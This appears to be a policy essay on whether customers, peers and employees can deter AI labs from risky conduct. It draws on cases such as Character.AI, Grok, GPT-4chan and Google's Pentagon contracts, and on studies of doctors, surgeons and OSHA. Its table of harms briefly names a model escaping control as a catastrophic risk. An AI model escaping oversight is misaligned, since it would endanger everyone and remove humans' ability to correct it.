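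Market penalties are hard to measure for AI labs. Several labs had no publicly traded shares before the listings planned for 2026, so nobody can run an event study on their earlier scandals. Google and Microsoft are publicly traded, but their share prices mostly reflect search, advertising and office software. Armour and colleagues found that larger companies lose a smaller share of their value after a scandal, though the effect disappeared in some versions of the test.

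### Sorting the harms of AI

The studies suggest asking of each risk who would suffer and what those people could withhold from the lab.

| Harm | Who suffers | What they could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A model leaks a company's files | Business customers | Contracts worth a lot of money |
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | Users and their families | Subscriptions, if the user wants to leave |
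| Someone makes fake sexual images of a stranger | The person in the picture | Usually nothing |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | The hospital and its patients | Little, unless the hospital is a customer |
| A model helps someone start a pandemic, or escapes control | Everyone | Nothing in time to matter |

In the last row, "everyone" includes the lab's customers, investors and staff, but for the purpose of deterrence catastrophic risk still works like harm to strangers, because leaving doesn't protect the person who leaves. Someone who closes an account at a crooked bank is safe from that bank, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription because the company might cause a pandemic loses a useful chatbot and faces the same risk of a pandemic as before. Selling shares doesn't make a shareholder any safer either. Each of them would be better off if all of them acted, but none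 gains much from acting alone.

Punishment for polluters and banks comes after someone discovers the damage. A large enough AI catastrophe may leave no working market to mark down the lab's shares. Any informal punishment would therefore have to come earlier, for skipped tests or a near miss, when nobody has died and the lab can say that nothing went wrong.

A lab's commercial interest in its reputation should make it careful about privacy, reliability and the wellbeing of paying users. But it can be careful about these and still take large risks with everyone else. Customers who judge a lab by its product may wrongly assume it is also careful about outsiders.

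### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, should be an easy case for market discipline because the people it harmed were its own users. Several families sued, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or hurt themselves after using it. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million, according to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

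There is little sign that customers left Character.AI in disgust, which makes it hard to call this a reputational sanction that worked. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company expected its annualized revenue to grow from about $30 million to $50 million by the end of 2025, a period when families were suing it. After the bankruptcy, state attorneys general were still citing more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), although that may be an old count.

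The company did change its product, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. A lawyer for the families called it "the only time in 30 years of litigation" that a company had taken responsibility in this way.

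The remark comes from Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Kentucky's attorney general was more critical, pointing out in a complaint that minors could still use other parts of the service.

The customers pushed in the opposite direction. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* describes young users objecting to the change on a site that drew about 184 million visits a month. Customers discipline a company only if they recognize the harm and want to get away from it. A lonely teenager attached to a chatbot may want more of it, and the parent who sees the danger often isn't the customer. So markets can fail to punish even harm to users when the harm is that the product is hard to give up.

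High costs also contributed to the bankruptcy. The company told the court that these costs, along with possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, had left it short of cash. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company admitted the business was unsustainable even without the legal trouble. The chief executive's figures, which Bot Mutiny takes from Koebler's reporting, support this. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing power alone cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Many employees quit, which the company attributed to doubt about its "long-term viability", without mentioning shame.

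The lawsuits probably hastened the end of a company that was already losing money. A frontier lab with richer backers could withstand the same lawsuits for much longer.

### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. They could do little to punish xAI as customers, and many had never used Grok.

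The order of events suggests that governments forced the change. The company first limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers, so it was probably not responding to a revolt by those subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Within days, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Public disgust surely helped to move the governments, but xAI backed down when it risked a legal sanction, the loss of access to whole countries.

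### Switching over the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread online, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

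This is the best example so far of customers moving between frontier labs because of conduct rather than quality or price, but it is still thin evidence. An app chart ranks recent downloads, most of them free, and someone who installs Claude in anger may be using ChatGPT again a week later. The ranking is also weak evidence about the business contracts that bring in much of a lab's money. Nor were customers acting purely out of concern for strangers, since Americans who object to mass surveillance of Americans are themselves at risk.

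OpenAI soon amended its agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance. Its staff were also complaining at the time, so nobody can say how much customers influenced the change.

The episode also showed a customer punishing restraint. The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's limits, and the government withdrew its business. Users who switched to Claude rewarded those limits, but most of them had far less to spend. Whether customers make labs more careful therefore depends partly on what the largest customers want.

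### Disliked and still in business

Even if harm to strangers rarely moves customers, general dislike of AI might. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 22% of Gen Z told Gallup they were excited. The labs' leaders went on talking much as before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated a warning about a "serious employment crisis", and OpenAI's Sam Altman complained of "fear-based marketing". They were arguing about how to describe the technology, and neither offered to build it differently.

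Public dislike does little harm to the labs while people keep using their products. One student told researchers that she felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even when it conflicted with her ethics. Someone in that position can truthfully express dislike to a pollster and still remain a customer for years.

Public dislike of AI has had more effect on data center construction. Axios cites a CNBC count of 48 projects, worth more than $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. In Missouri, residents voted out half of a city council over a $6 billion project, which then failed. Those residents had a vote on something the labs need, which most people who dislike AI lack. But blocking a data center makes computing power scarcer for careful and careless labs alike, so it gives neither a reason to run more tests.

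## When peer judgment changes professionals' conduct

Few customers will give up a good product on a stranger's behalf, but a doctor can think less of a careless partner without giving anything up, and the partner still has to share an office with that doctor the next day. Researchers have measured how much peer judgment matters to doctors, scientists and financial advisers, and the results differ a lot between the three.

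### Doctors who saw their own numbers

Antibiotics don't work on colds or flu, but doctors often prescribe them anyway, partly because writing a prescription is quicker than explaining why it won't help. Overuse breeds resistant bacteria, so much of the harm falls on people the doctor will never meet. Careless AI development also puts strangers at risk, so needless prescribing is a closer parallel to it than cheating a customer is.

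In 2016 the medical journal JAMA published a randomized trial of three ways to discourage needless prescribing. The researchers taught the guidelines to 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and assigned them to one or more of the three methods, or none, for 18 months. The first, suggested alternatives, showed other treatments on the screen and involved no social pressure. The second, accountable justification, asked the doctor to type a reason for the prescription into the patient's record. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes a pilot of this method in which colleagues could read the reason, and a doctor who left the box empty got a note that no justification had been given. The third, peer comparison, was a monthly email comparing the doctor's rate of needless prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

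| Needless prescribing, % of relevant visits | At the start | After 18 months | A year after the trial ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Accountable justification | 23.2 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

Even the doctors who received no intervention cut their rate by 11 percentage points, perhaps because they had taken the same training and knew researchers were monitoring them. Peer comparison cut the rate by about 5 points more, and accountable justification by about 7 more. The extra fall for suggested alternatives could have been due to chance, so only the two methods with a social element clearly did better than no intervention.

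CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports what happened in the year after the emails and prompts stopped. Needless prescribing rose in all three groups, and only the peer comparison group was still significantly below the controls a year later. The researchers suggested that careful prescribing may have become part of how those doctors saw themselves. The doctors got their scores by email, and neither patients nor newspapers saw a ranking, so the trial didn't test an outside specialist's claim to CIDRAP that "public shaming works".

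The effect doesn't always appear. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that clearly needless prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits in the pilot trial, but none of the three methods had a significant effect on it. There may have been little needless prescribing left for colleagues' opinions to change.

Audit and feedback means measuring professionals' work and showing them how it compares with a standard. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found 292 randomized studies of the practice. An analysis in one of its reviews linked larger effects to poor initial performance, repeated reports, explicit targets, and feedback from a supervisor or colleague. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices*, a review of feedback to doctors who order scans, found too few studies to confirm that it matters who gives the feedback.

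All these doctors had little to gain from the bad habit. A needless prescription saves a few minutes and avoids an argument, so G in the deterrence condition is tiny and a mildly embarrassing email can outweigh it. An engineer deciding whether to rerun a failed test late on a Friday has similarly little to gain from skipping it, but a chief executive deciding whether to release a model before a rival does has much more at stake.

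### Surgeons on a public list

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both kinds of rates in November 1992. These report cards gave surgeons reason to improve because patients might choose someone else and a surgeon might hate to rank below colleagues.

In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), Jonathan Kolstad separated the financial and intrinsic motives behind surgeons' responses to report cards in Pennsylvania. He measured the financial incentive by estimating how far the report cards would move patients between surgeons. He then compared surgeons' response to that incentive with their response to new information about performance that had no bearing on patient demand. The response to the new information was four times as large. Since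 the report cards were public, this result doesn't show whether surgeons cared about their colleagues' opinion or only about their own.

Surgeons could also improve their scores more quickly by turning away the patients most likely to die. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They measured how sick each patient was by hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year, then compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania with that in other states.

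After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were between 3.7% and 5.3% less severely ill than the trend elsewhere would predict. To check whether people in those states were just getting healthier, the researchers also looked at heart attack patients, who usually go to the nearest hospital whether or not its surgeons want the case. Those patients had not become less ill, which suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier bypass patients. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons admitted that they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

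The sickest patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who had a second heart attack rose by half a point, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was mixed. Sicker patients also became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which was a benefit, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm overall, at least in the short run. Earlier studies had reported dramatic improvements in New York, but most counted only patients who had the operation, so they missed those whom surgeons had turned away.

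The states adjusted surgeons' scores for how sick each patient was, but a surgeon examining a patient can spot risks that the adjustment misses. A few unlucky deaths could also put a good surgeon at the bottom of the list, which makes hard cases unattractive even when the adjustment is right on average.

### Scientists after a retraction

Scientists can show what they think of a colleague's work by citing it or leaving it out. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) tracked citations to authors' older papers after a journal retracted one of their articles. Compared with closely matched papers by other people, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year, even for papers up to a decade old. The loss disappeared when authors reported the error themselves.

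Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by about 10% after one of their papers was retracted. Eminent scientists lost more than lesser-known ones when the cause was fraud or other misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake.

Forgiving honest errors makes people more willing to admit them. An AI researcher who expects the same treatment for admitting a flawed safety test as for hiding one has little reason to admit it.

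Citations are an imperfect measure of disapproval, though, because someone who stops citing a fraudster may only be worried that the fraudster's other papers are wrong too. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* offers a way to tell disapproval from this worry, because a sexual misconduct allegation usually has no bearing on whether a finding is true. Scholars accused of sexual misconduct lost more citations than those accused of scientific misconduct, which suggests that academics punish conduct that poses no risk to their own research. The study found no significant loss for scientific misconduct. Its estimate for papers that had not been retracted was about 1.8 fewer citations a year, small enough to be due to chance, so this is weak evidence against the earlier results.

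Peers can also reward misconduct for years before anyone notices it. In *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, six authors with extreme numbers of retractions accounted for a fifth of all retracted randomized trials, and five of them were among the most-cited scientists over their careers. Their colleagues had admired the work without checking it. Like the share-price studies, this research covers only people who were caught.

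### Advisers who find another firm

Losing a job is a far harsher penalty than losing citations. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2016), Egan, Matvos and Seru examined whether financial advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, using the employment and disciplinary records of about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only disclosures that clearly pointed to wrongdoing, such as regulatory offenses and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favor. About one adviser in thirteen had at least one such disclosure.

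Roughly half of financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterward, compared with a normal turnover rate of 19% a year. But 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. They tended to move to firms that paid less, had more recorded misconduct, and were less likely to fire people for new offenses. Advisers with a misconduct record were five times as likely to commit misconduct as the average adviser.

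People who change jobs may differ from people who stay, so Egan and colleagues also looked at firms that had closed, where everyone had to find new work whatever their record. The results were about the same. The researchers suggest that the market has split, with some firms selling honesty to customers who check records and others serving customers who don't know the records exist. At Oppenheimer & Co., more than one adviser in seven had a misconduct record, compared with about one in thirty-six at USAA Financial Advisors.

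The advisers harmed paying customers, which is the kind of harm markets punish best, and anyone could look up the records for free. Offenders could still find work because only some firms had to be willing to hire them, even if most of the industry disapproved.

### How AI research compares

Peer judgment worked best where doctors agreed on which prescriptions were unnecessary, could count them, and were told their numbers by people whose opinion they valued. It also helps if professionals cannot easily move to an employer that tolerates the conduct. AI research meets each of these conditions only partly.

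Agreement matters because people hesitate to condemn a colleague over something their other colleagues would defend. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, psychologists rated how legitimate various reasons for retracting a paper were. Their average ratings were 99 for data fraud, 80 for failure to get ethics approval, and 30 for moral concerns that the conclusions could harm vulnerable groups. Almost everybody gave fraud the same rating, while ratings of harm varied widely.

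A paper with upsetting conclusions is not much like a dangerous AI model, so the figure of 30 shouldn't be applied directly to AI, but the pattern looks similar. AI researchers would readily agree that faking a test result is wrong, but they have argued for years about whether building more capable models is wrong. Skipping a required procedure, such as the tests in a lab's own safety framework, falls between these. The high rating for ethics approval suggests that professionals will condemn someone for skipping a required step even when they disagree about the harm, which makes skipped procedures the most promising target for peer pressure. Peer pressure only works if the procedure is clear. When critics accused OpenAI of skipping protections for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said that the wording was ambiguous, which gave colleagues who might have objected an easy reason not to.

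Measurement is harder in AI than in a clinic, where records show diagnoses alongside prescriptions. Teammates at a lab know which tests ran, but researchers elsewhere see mostly what the lab publishes. The number of tests is also a poor measure of how thorough they were.

A lab could still copy the antibiotic trial cheaply by sending each team a monthly email with the share of planned safety tests it finished before release, alongside the best teams' figures. As the surgeons' example suggests, a team that wanted a better score could plan fewer tests or avoid the models most likely to fail, so somebody outside the team would have to write the plan. Ranking whole labs by how few dangerous behaviors their tests uncover would be worse, since a lab could climb the ranking by testing less thoroughly.

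The effect of peer judgment also depends on whose respect a researcher wants. The antibiotic emails described careful doctors as top performers, but in AI the most admired researchers are often those who made models more capable. A lab researcher's closest colleagues work to the same deadlines, may own shares in the same company, and are likely to be grateful to the person who got the model out on time. A safety critic at a university might be better informed about the risk but doesn't attend the lab's meetings.

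Senior people inside the labs could probably change this more easily than outsiders, if Cochrane's result about supervisors holds up. A head of research who praises a team for delaying a launch would probably influence staff more than critical articles would. But that person is often under the most pressure to launch. Staff seem to know that their employer's opinion matters as well as their colleagues'. In July 2026, 1,134 lab employees signed a public call to pace AI development, and 267 of them withheld their names, according to a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir (2026) posted.

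The comparison with financial advisers is the most worrying. Advisers with a misconduct record usually had to accept lower pay at a worse firm, but only a handful of labs compete for frontier researchers, and a lab in a hurry may pay more than a careful one. There is also no public record of which engineers agreed to cut a test short, so an employer who wanted to avoid them would have to rely on gossip. Gossip may work better in a field this small than among 650,000 financial advisers.

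### The GPT-4chan statement

AI researchers tried a formal condemnation in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular YouTube videos about AI, had trained a language model called GPT-4chan on more than three million threads from a 4chan forum full of racist and sexist abuse. He then used it to put more than 30,000 posts on 4chan without saying that a machine had written them, and offered the model for download.

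Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, organized a statement saying that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure". It had 360 signatures by 5 July. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* lists signatories from Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind as well as many universities. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, but objected to deploying the bot among people who didn't know what it was. They also acknowledged that the AI community had no norms for releasing such models responsibly, so they were trying to create a standard by punishing someone for breaking it. Biologists who condemned the scientist behind the first gene-edited babies in 2018 could point to a much firmer consensus.

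Kilcher didn't accept that he had done anything wrong. He called the project a prank, and according to Fortune (2022) he repeatedly asked one critic for a concrete instance of harm and complained of being "elegantly ignored". Such an instance is hard to identify when the forum was already full of abuse. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* defended him, calling a letter against a single independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

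The signatories also controlled very little that Kilcher needed. He earned his living as chief technology officer of a startup, and his audience didn't depend on Stanford's approval. By the following spring he was one of the leaders of OpenAssistant, an open project in which thousands of volunteers helped build a chatbot, so many people in the field were still happy to work with him.

Hugging Face, which hosted the model, had more power over him. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the experiment, and the company began restricting access on 7 June 2022, then cut it off altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Vee (2022) notes in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could use it to produce similar text. Delangue said that Hugging Face would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of the 4chan experiment if he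 had asked first. Private advice beforehand might have been more effective than the 360 signatures, but only if Kilcher had wanted it.

A similar case ended differently. In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there for months without telling its users. Some of the AI accounts posed as trauma counselors or victims of sexual violence. Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who had also signed the GPT-4chan statement, told The Atlantic that it was the worst breach of internet research ethics she had seen. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

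Reddit was threatening legal action at the time, so peer criticism was not the only pressure on the Zurich researchers. But they wanted to publish a paper, and other academics could refuse to review, edit or cite it. Kilcher mostly wanted an audience, and the controversy probably enlarged it. Researchers at frontier labs fall somewhere between the two. Those who still publish and hope to return to a university have much more reason to care what the wider field thinks of them than those whose best work stays secret and whose wealth depends on the next model selling well.

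## Whether employees can make disapproval costly

A company can't operate without its workers, so it can't ignore their disapproval as easily as a university critic's. Whether workers can use this leverage depends partly on whether they can act together. The best evidence on this comes from American workplace safety.

### The employers OSHA named

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects US workplaces for hazards, has only about 2,000 inspectors, so in May 2009 its headquarters turned to publicity. Regional offices were supposed to send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). One release listed missing guardrails and makeshift wiring at a Georgia poultry plant, and the local paper ran the story the same day. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied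 how such publicity affected other employers nearby.

Johnson compared employers fined just above OSHA's cutoff for publicizing fines with those fined just below it, because comparing the worst offenders with everyone else would show little about the effect of publicity. A factory fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000. OSHA had not told employers about the cutoff, so they couldn't aim to stay under it, and which side they landed on was largely chance. Johnson also checked that the two groups had similar records of past violations and were about equally likely to have a union.

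Regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by about 24 percentage points. When inspectors later visited other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers, they found 0.40 fewer violations on average if the original company had been just over the cutoff than if it had been just under. Since only about a quarter of the crossings produced an extra press release, each release must have had roughly four times that effect:

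0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

A press release cut violations by 73%, or about 1.7, from the average of 2.3 at workplaces near a company just under the cutoff. The margin of error is wide, and the true reduction could be as small as 0.4 violations. The reduction also shrank with distance, to about 0.7 violations at 50 kilometers.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need to carry out 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the number at 40 or more based on the same 73% fall, so the conversion into inspections is much less certain than the fall itself.

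Violations fell just as much for other hazards as for those named in the press release, which suggests that employers weren't simply learning which rules OSHA was enforcing. Johnson thought they feared their workers' reaction, and tested this by comparing places with strong and weak unions.

| Workplaces within 10 km of the named company | Average violations | Change after a press release |
|---|---|---|
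| Counties where unions were more common | 2.37 | −1.77 |
| Counties where unions were less common | 2.18 | 0.00 |
| States without a right-to-work law | 2.47 | −1.69 |
| States with a right-to-work law | 1.86 | +0.16 |

Right-to-work laws weaken unions by letting workers benefit from a union's contract without paying dues. The small rise in states with these laws could easily be due to chance, so publicity worked only where workers had some bargaining power. It worked even in workplaces without a union, probably because their employers want to avoid giving workers a reason to form one.

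Johnson couldn't assign unions to counties at random, and places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways. The same comparison for serious accidents found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Customers were also an audience for OSHA's publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its violations.

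The comparison with AI is limited because workers who demanded safer factories were protecting themselves from the unguarded machines they operated. Quitting an AI lab doesn't protect an engineer from a dangerous model, so staff who object to their lab's conduct must do so for other people's sake, or because they don't want to have taken part.

### Scarce talent as a substitute for a union

Few AI researchers belong to a union. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that 3.7% of American computing and mathematical workers do, compared with 10% in other industries. But a leading researcher would be much harder for a lab to replace than a line worker would be for a poultry plant.

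In May 2025 Reuters reported that estimates of how many people can lead work on a frontier model ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand, and that top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year. A month later Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an interest in making a rival look desperate. These figures are more than a year old, and they describe a small elite within companies that employ thousands.

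Researchers also move between labs often. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one, also in Anthropic's favor. Some may have wanted a lab with a better reputation for safety, but Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were gaining value, so this is weak evidence that they moved for reasons of conscience.

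Scarcity gives researchers some of the leverage a union would, because it makes each departure harder for a lab to absorb. According to Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the staff, DeepMind hasn't laid anyone off in years and its managers worry a great deal about people leaving. But scarcity doesn't help researchers act together. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 300 researchers object to a release with shortened tests, and that the lab couldn't go ahead if all 30 quit. If each expects to be the only one to complain, each expects to annoy a manager without changing the release date. So they keep quiet, and the lab never learns how close it came to losing them. A union could ask all 30 what they would do and then speak for them without naming anyone.

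### The price of work that people disapprove of

If disapproval makes a job less attractive, the employer may be able to fix the problem with money. Adam Smith noticed this in 1776, when he argued that opera singers earned so much partly because the public thought their profession disreputable. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber put the idea into a simple formula in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024). A person accepts a job if

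w − c − θm ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of the effort, m is how immoral people think the job is, θ is how much this person minds doing immoral work, and u is the value of their next best option.

Suppose three equally good engineers could each earn $500,000 for similar work elsewhere. One doesn't mind working for a notorious lab, another would want $100,000 extra, and the third $400,000 extra. A lab that needs only one can hire the first for $500,000. If it needs two and pays them equally, it must offer $600,000 each, and if it needs all three, $900,000 each. The wage depends on the most reluctant person the lab has to hire, so stigma costs the lab little if it can fill its jobs with people who don't mind.

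To test this, Schneider and colleagues ran small labor markets in a laboratory. Participants named the lowest wage they would accept for a task, and their answers and the number of jobs available determined the market wage. In one version, the job required them to lie and reduce a donation to a good cause, while another version involved almost the same task without the lie or the harm. Other people could find out who had taken the job. The immoral work paid more, and the difference persisted as participants gained experience.

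The researchers also measured separately how much each participant minded acting immorally. Those who minded least were hired more often, but only for the immoral work. In Swiss employment data, industries that people rated as immoral also paid more, even after the researchers controlled for many differences between workers and jobs. Those industries may pay more for other reasons, but the experiment rules such reasons out because its two jobs differed only in the lie and the harm.

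A second experiment is relevant to whether careful people should work inside the labs. People with stronger moral concerns avoided a harmful job, apparently because they didn't want to be involved in the work at all. Yet the number of jobs was fixed, so turning one down only made room for someone else, and those who took the job could give up some of their pay to reduce the harm. Someone who cared only about results should therefore have been keen to take it.

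So disapproval can drive conscientious people out of a lab even when they could do some good there, which supports the worry that shunning lab staff leaves careless people in charge. But the people who took the immoral job gave up pay to reduce its harm surprisingly often, and more often than people hired for a charitable version of the task gave up pay to increase its benefit. The researchers weren't sure why, though they found some signs that the higher wages made people more generous. It would be rash to expect the same from a lab's staff, who would have to give up more than part of an experimental payment to reduce harm.

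Real companies do lose recruits over their reputation. Schneider and colleagues mention that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data, and that tobacco companies warn their shareholders that reputation can make hiring harder. But frontier labs can afford to pay researchers much more to make up for a bad reputation. Paying 1,000 researchers an extra $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion, which is less than the largest labs spend on computing power.

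### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers can also withhold their work from an institution that doesn't employ them. In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a center for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that it would join the global competition to develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organized a boycott, and more than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

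In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), the signatories promised not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any project involving it until Shin gave an assurance that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". He gave it almost immediately. The researchers had planned to release the letter on 4 April and called off the boycott on 9 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

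In one respect, ostracism succeeded quickly here. KAIST wanted to remain part of international science, the signatories could exclude it, and they gave it an easy way back. A boycott with no stated end would have given Shin much less reason to answer.

But KAIST gave up very little. Park (2018) reports in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that, during the boycott, KAIST said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defense research. The center's four main tasks were a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, pilot training and object tracking. According to Park, Walsh complained that Shin's first letter left some of his questions unanswered. The signatories accepted Shin's word, and their terms gave nobody the right to inspect the center.

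The partnership continued. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems agreed to support KAIST's graduate school of AI for three years and give its students preference for jobs and internships (Lee, *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*). KAIST also houses a separate center for AI in electronic warfare, which Hanwha Systems set up with an aircraft maker and an AI company (Chen, *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center*). Neither arrangement shows that KAIST broke its promise, since much military AI leaves a human in control. The boycott may have kept KAIST from working on a few kinds of weapon, or it may have produced a promise not to do something KAIST had never planned.

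### Google and the Pentagon

A few weeks later, staff at Google won a larger concession. Google had been helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles pledging not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. For years people cited Maven as proof that technology workers could set moral limits on their employers.

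Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The number of signatures later rose to about a thousand. Google signed the deal and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

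Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former staff what had changed since 2018. One answer was that layoffs across the industry had made people more cautious. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had learned from the episode and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the new contract because Google had never clearly told them.

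Refusing had also become much more expensive for the company. Google lost a contract when it gave up Maven, but when Anthropic refused similar terms in 2026, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted such terms, so a Google engineer who wanted to leave on principle had fewer companies to move to. G had therefore risen and L had fallen in the deterrence condition.

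Staff had some success in 2026 at OpenAI, which amended its Pentagon agreement after complaints from employees and customers, as described above. Google's deal seems to have been more permissive. Legal experts told Nolan that it put no enforceable limits on surveillance and obliged Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Yet it attracted less protest, even inside the company. The DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues hadn't heard of the protest letter because there was no internal communication about it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, so quiet persuasion by at least one well-placed insider had failed.

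Employees of different labs have tried to act together, which would, if it worked, keep rivals from accepting what one lab refuses. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports a letter in which Google and OpenAI staff asked their executives to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon anyway.

Some staff at DeepMind's London office decided they needed an actual union. In April 2026, 98% of voters in a ballot of union members there supported seeking recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted. In May it declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)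 reports.

The talks went badly, and on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, to order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) says that about 1,000 staff would qualify. The organizers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds and plan to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. But according to Steinhorn, management argues that a recognized union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. If that is right, the staff could win their ballot and still have no formal say over what they build.

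Nearly all of these protests were about military work. A weapons contract is a good target for a campaign because it is easy to establish that one exists, and many people already object to weapons. A shortened safety test is harder to organize around because colleagues may disagree about whether it was adequate. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff at American labs worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and thought this might yet lead them to unionize. The July 2026 call by lab employees for slower AI development may be an early sign of this.

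### The week OpenAI's staff chose their chief executive

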